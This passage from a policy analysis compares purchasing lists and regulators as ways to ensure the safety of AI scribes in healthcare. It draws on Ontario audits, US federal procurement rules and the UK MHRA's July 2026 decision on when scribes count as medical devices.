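The best reply to this objection is that a central list needs few experts. The yearly test of 29 scribes costed earlier would take three permanent staff and some part-time clinicians, whom an agency could hire or borrow from a university. The objection is much stronger against schemes that leave the checking to each hospital, because every hospital would then need experts.

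Independence is harder to secure, because a buyer has usually promised someone that the product will arrive, while a regulator loses nothing by refusing it. Ontario's Ministry of Health initiated the scribe programme, so a finding that no scribe was good enough would have embarrassed the government that asked for the test.

Ontario's identity-checking system is better evidence for Sanchez-Graells than the scribes are, because the buyer had a clear rule to follow. The province's AI Directive tells ministries to choose products that are trained on representative data and can explain their reasoning, and to test them with diverse users. The Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement, which wrote the directive, nevertheless bought a proprietary face-matching product that the Auditor General found did not clearly explain how it reached decisions. The ministry also did not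 question gaps in the supplier's test reports. Its staff presumably understood the rules, so the failure looks more like unwillingness to follow them than inability.

Supporters of relying on purchasing could answer that an auditor did catch the ministry, which has since widened its testing, and that auditing a buyer doesn't require a new regulator. But the supplier's reports dated from 2022 and 2023, and the audit came out in May 2026. Auditors also visit a given programme only occasionally, while a product can change every month.

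Regulators face some of the same pressure as government buyers to let products through. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up a commission on healthcare AI whose mission included attracting investment and making the NHS "the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world", according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). An agency with that brief has an interest in products reaching the market. But it is less involved in the purchase than a health ministry, and it doesn't have to find another supplier if it rejects a product.

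Sanchez-Graells would have an independent authority approve AI before public bodies use it. That would be better than any list described so far, but neither Ontario nor England has such an authority, and doctors are already using AI scribes. Until one exists, his criticisms are most useful as arguments for having independent evaluators assess the products on a list and for publishing the results.

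### Products that never go through the list

A list protects patients only when their clinicians buy from it, and Ontario's clinicians don't have to. Nobody has published what share of them use unlisted AI scribes. The closest evidence is about Ontario public servants' use of general AI websites at work.

Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI site the government had approved. It kept staff questions inside the government's secure environment and had been available to all staff since October 2024. The Auditor General reported that it accounted for about 6 percent of staff use of popular generative AI sites between 22 April and 18 August 2025, and unapproved sites accounted for the rest.

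These figures measure use, not the number of users, so a few enthusiasts could account for a large share. They also don't mean that 94 percent of use was dangerous. Staff visited about 400 AI websites over roughly the same months, and 244 of them scored five or lower out of ten for security. Microsoft, which sells the approved product, made the software that did the scoring. Even so, the public servants had a free, approved tool on their computers, and most of their AI use was on other tools.

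Approval didn't always protect the staff who did use Copilot Chat, because those who opened it in Chrome or Firefox without logging in to their government account could bypass the data protection that had justified its approval. A listed scribe could fail in the same way if a doctor signed up for the consumer version instead of the one the province had assessed.

The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk websites and that Copilot Chat now has about 23,000 monthly users, or roughly 42 percent of staff. The Auditor General hasn't verified this. If it is right, an employer can move people towards an approved tool by blocking the others, but Supply Ontario can't block tools on a private clinic's computers.

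Some AI comes into use without being bought. In the Ontario hospital breach of September 2024, a former staff member had used the unapproved transcription tool. The hospital had not chosen it, so a purchasing list would have helped little. Blocking unknown software from joining meetings and removing staff from invitations when they leave would have helped more.

American cities have the same problem with ordinary office purchases. Nari Johnson of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that cities often acquired AI without a formal tender. Some purchases were too small to need one, some used contracts other public bodies had already negotiated, and some tools were free. Nineteen interviews are too few to show what share of their AI cities acquire in these ways.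 But in all three cases, cities skip the stage when an official would normally ask a supplier for evidence.

Shared contracts are an exception because they are a kind of list. Every city using one would benefit if the body that negotiated it had tested the products, but if that body had checked only the price, all of those cities would lack that testing.

#### When a stricter list makes things worse

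Tougher requirements could lead clinicians to switch to unlisted AI scribes, because their preferred scribe fails or because testing makes listed products more expensive. Suppose, using invented figures, that listed scribes make serious errors in 4 percent of notes and unlisted ones in 6 percent, and that a new test halves the rate among listed products. The rate would fall to 2 percent for clinicians who keep using listed scribes but rise to 6 percent for those who switch.

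| Situation | Share of notes from listed scribes | Serious errors, listed | Serious errors, unlisted | Serious errors in all notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 80% | 4% | 6% | 4.4% |
| After the test, and nobody leaves | 80% | 2% | 6% | 2.8% |
| After the test, and some leave | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4.0% |
| After the test, and most leave | 30% | 2% | 6% | 4.8% |

In this example, patients as a whole are better off as long as listed scribes still write more than 40 percent of the notes, so the test would have to drive away half of the list's users to do harm. An agency should still track that share, because a list can look better every year while covering fewer patients.

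A government can get clinicians to use listed products without passing a law by funding only those products, as the United States does with body armour and Canada Health Infoway did with AI scribes. Ontario could also let only listed scribes connect directly to its planned shared medical record. Doctors could still paste in notes from other products, but few would want to do that 30 times a day.

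### What else governments want from a list

A regulator for AI scribes would focus mainly on safety, but governments use purchasing lists for several aims, which compete with safety. Ontario gave vendors points for having a presence in the province to try to help local industry. Governments also want their staff to adopt AI. Ontario aims to be the "most AI-enabled government in Canada", and an official who has to meet that aim has little reason to remove products from a list.

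US federal purchasing has also had a political aim since July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to put accuracy first and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, OMB told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

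The order also shaped GSA's AI clause. The supplier's duty to make "reasonable efforts" on accuracy and uncertainty closely follows the order's description of truth-seeking. The order told agencies to charge suppliers for decommissioning a model when a contract is ended for noncompliance, which is probably why the clause covers those costs but no other losses. A federal hospital with a faulty AI product therefore has to rely on a remedy designed for disputes about political bias.

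Truth-seeking and safety overlap, since a model that flags uncertainty is less likely to write a note describing a physical examination that never happened. Neutrality is much harder to test, because people disagree about what a neutral answer is, and it is almost irrelevant to a medical note. Officials have limited time to evaluate a product, so checking its politics leaves them less time to look for errors.

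The White House wrote the neutrality rules into federal purchasing without a vote in Congress, and the next president can remove them the same way. A safety test that exists only in a tender document, with no statute behind it, is just as easy to drop. Mulligan and Bamberger's demand for public reasons therefore seems more important, because an agency that has to explain a change of criteria will find it harder to abandon a test quietly.

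Minimum scores would let governments keep these other aims, because a product would have to pass on accuracy and security before it could earn points for local jobs or anything else.

### What a regulator adds

A regulator's rules cover everyone who sells a product, including companies that never apply to join a list. The MHRA can order a company to stop supplying a dangerous medical device, and ignoring the order is an offence. An agency that runs a list can only stop sending customers to the company. A regulator can also demand information from a supplier that has no contract with any public body.

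These powers are useful only for products that the regulator covers. In July 2026, the MHRA decided that they don't cover ordinary AI scribes.

#### The UK's line between scribes and medical devices

The decision depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, as shown by its instructions, labels and advertising. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, and the table describes six of them.

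| Product | Medical device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a summary of the visit for the clinician to check | No | It only documents the conversation |
| Suggests billing or diagnosis codes for conditions that someone named aloud | No | It matches words to a reference list |
| Writes the same summary, but the advertising claims that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes | The manufacturer claims a medical purpose |
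| Offers optional "insights" with possible diagnoses, plus a warning not to rely on them | Yes | The feature has a medical purpose despite the warning |
| Suggests diagnoses from dictation and test results | Yes | The clinician may rely on the suggestion without seeing the reasoning |
| Saves its notes unreviewed and orders tests by itself | Yes | It makes decisions that a clinician would otherwise make |

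A device that provides "decisive information" for a diagnosis falls into Class IIa, and an outside body must certify it before sale. Scribes that qualify as devices but don't provide such information can stay in Class I.

By this test, some products on Ontario's list would probably be medical devices in Britain. DocSplain, for example, offers second opinions and patient triage. But a plain scribe is not a device however badly it performs, because under the guidance unintended outputs "do not inherently introduce new intended purposes". This holds even for a scribe that writes "no masses found" after a visit with no examination. The MHRA expects manufacturers to design against such errors, but it leaves the safe use of products outside the device rules to their buyers.

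The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that software summarising a conversation always does more than record it, because it has to decide which parts matter. If it leaves out a symptom, the next doctor may make a different diagnosis. The college also points out that two similar products could face different rules because they are advertised differently. This happens in the MHRA's own examples, where the same summary counts as a device in one but not the other.

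The college is right about what scribes do, but the MHRA may be right about the law, which defines a device by its intended purpose. A broader reading could bring in a lot of other office software that hospitals use, and the industry body techUK's *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026) welcomed the clarity. If the MHRA is right, plain scribes would come under the regulator only if the definition changed.

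The decision also weakened a purchasing rule. NHS England's registry had required every supplier to prove Class I registration, and the Royal College of Physicians called the guidance a departure from that. In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario had cited the English rule as an example of how to reduce errors in notes, and advised Supply Ontario to learn from other jurisdictions. Eleven weeks later a plain scribe had no legal duty to register. Copying the rule would have achieved little anyway, because nobody checks a scribe's accuracy before its supplier declares it a Class I device.

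It is unclear what the registry requires now. The NHS England letter that announced the change, which the head of the MHRA also signed, said the registry "remains available" but did not mention Class I. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, a guide from the law firm Bird & Bird that covers the new rules, says suppliers will generally still need to register their product as a device to be listed. Registration matters mainly because device makers must watch for problems after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The supplier of a plain scribe has no such legal duty, so a buyer who wants those reports has to ask for them in the contract.

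The letter asks NHS organisations to do this. Their contracts should let them monitor performance, audit the supplier and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". They should also check whether a new function has turned their scribe into a medical device. The regulator, which might have done this work for buyers, has therefore joined the country's largest health service in asking them to do it themselves.

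HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, has opened an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). The investigation may show how the scribes perform on the wards. HSSIB can compel people to give evidence, a power that no purchasing agency has over a hospital or a supplier.

#### The National Commission

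The MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its members published their report a year later, and in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026)). The commission's main conclusion was that regulators should monitor AI products throughout their use instead of relying on a single approval.

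In the commission's research, 73 percent of respondents disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65 percent wanted more monitoring after sale. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarises the commission's proposals, several of which closely match terms that a purchasing list could impose.

| Recommendation | Nearest equivalent in a purchasing list |
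|---|---|
| Contracts set out the risk controls and commitments of both manufacturer and healthcare provider | Standard terms in every clinic's agreement |
| More than self-registration for some Class I products | An independent test before listing |
| Staged authorisation, starting with healthcare providers that are ready for AI | A provisional place on the list |
| Regular performance reports, and a way for manufacturers to report a decline | Reports from live use |
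| Approval of planned changes in advance | An agreed rule on material changes |
| Fines for manufacturers that break the law | None; an agency can only use its contract or remove the product |
| Redress for patients who receive poor care | None; patients aren't parties to the contract |

An agency can write most of these recommendations into its terms tomorrow, but not the last two.

The commission wants contracts to share out responsibilities so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight" of looking after a product once it is in use. Such contracts could help NHS buyers of plain scribes even if the device rules never apply to those tools, because a hospital can demand these terms from any supplier. A national template would spare each hospital from negotiating its own.

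Accepting the recommendations doesn't put them into force. The government has published first steps for each one, and the MHRA has opened applications for a third phase of its AI Airlock testing scheme, focused on monitoring after sale (Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026)). Even once in force, most of the new oversight would apply only to medical devices. The commission recommended updating the legal definition of a device, but it is still undecided whether a new definition would include scribes that only write notes.

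In the meantime, NHS England's registry lists 30 products, and its requirement for Class I registration no longer matches the law. NHS England could stop requiring registration for plain scribes and ask instead for the results of an independent accuracy test. A general practice would learn more from those results than from the registration.
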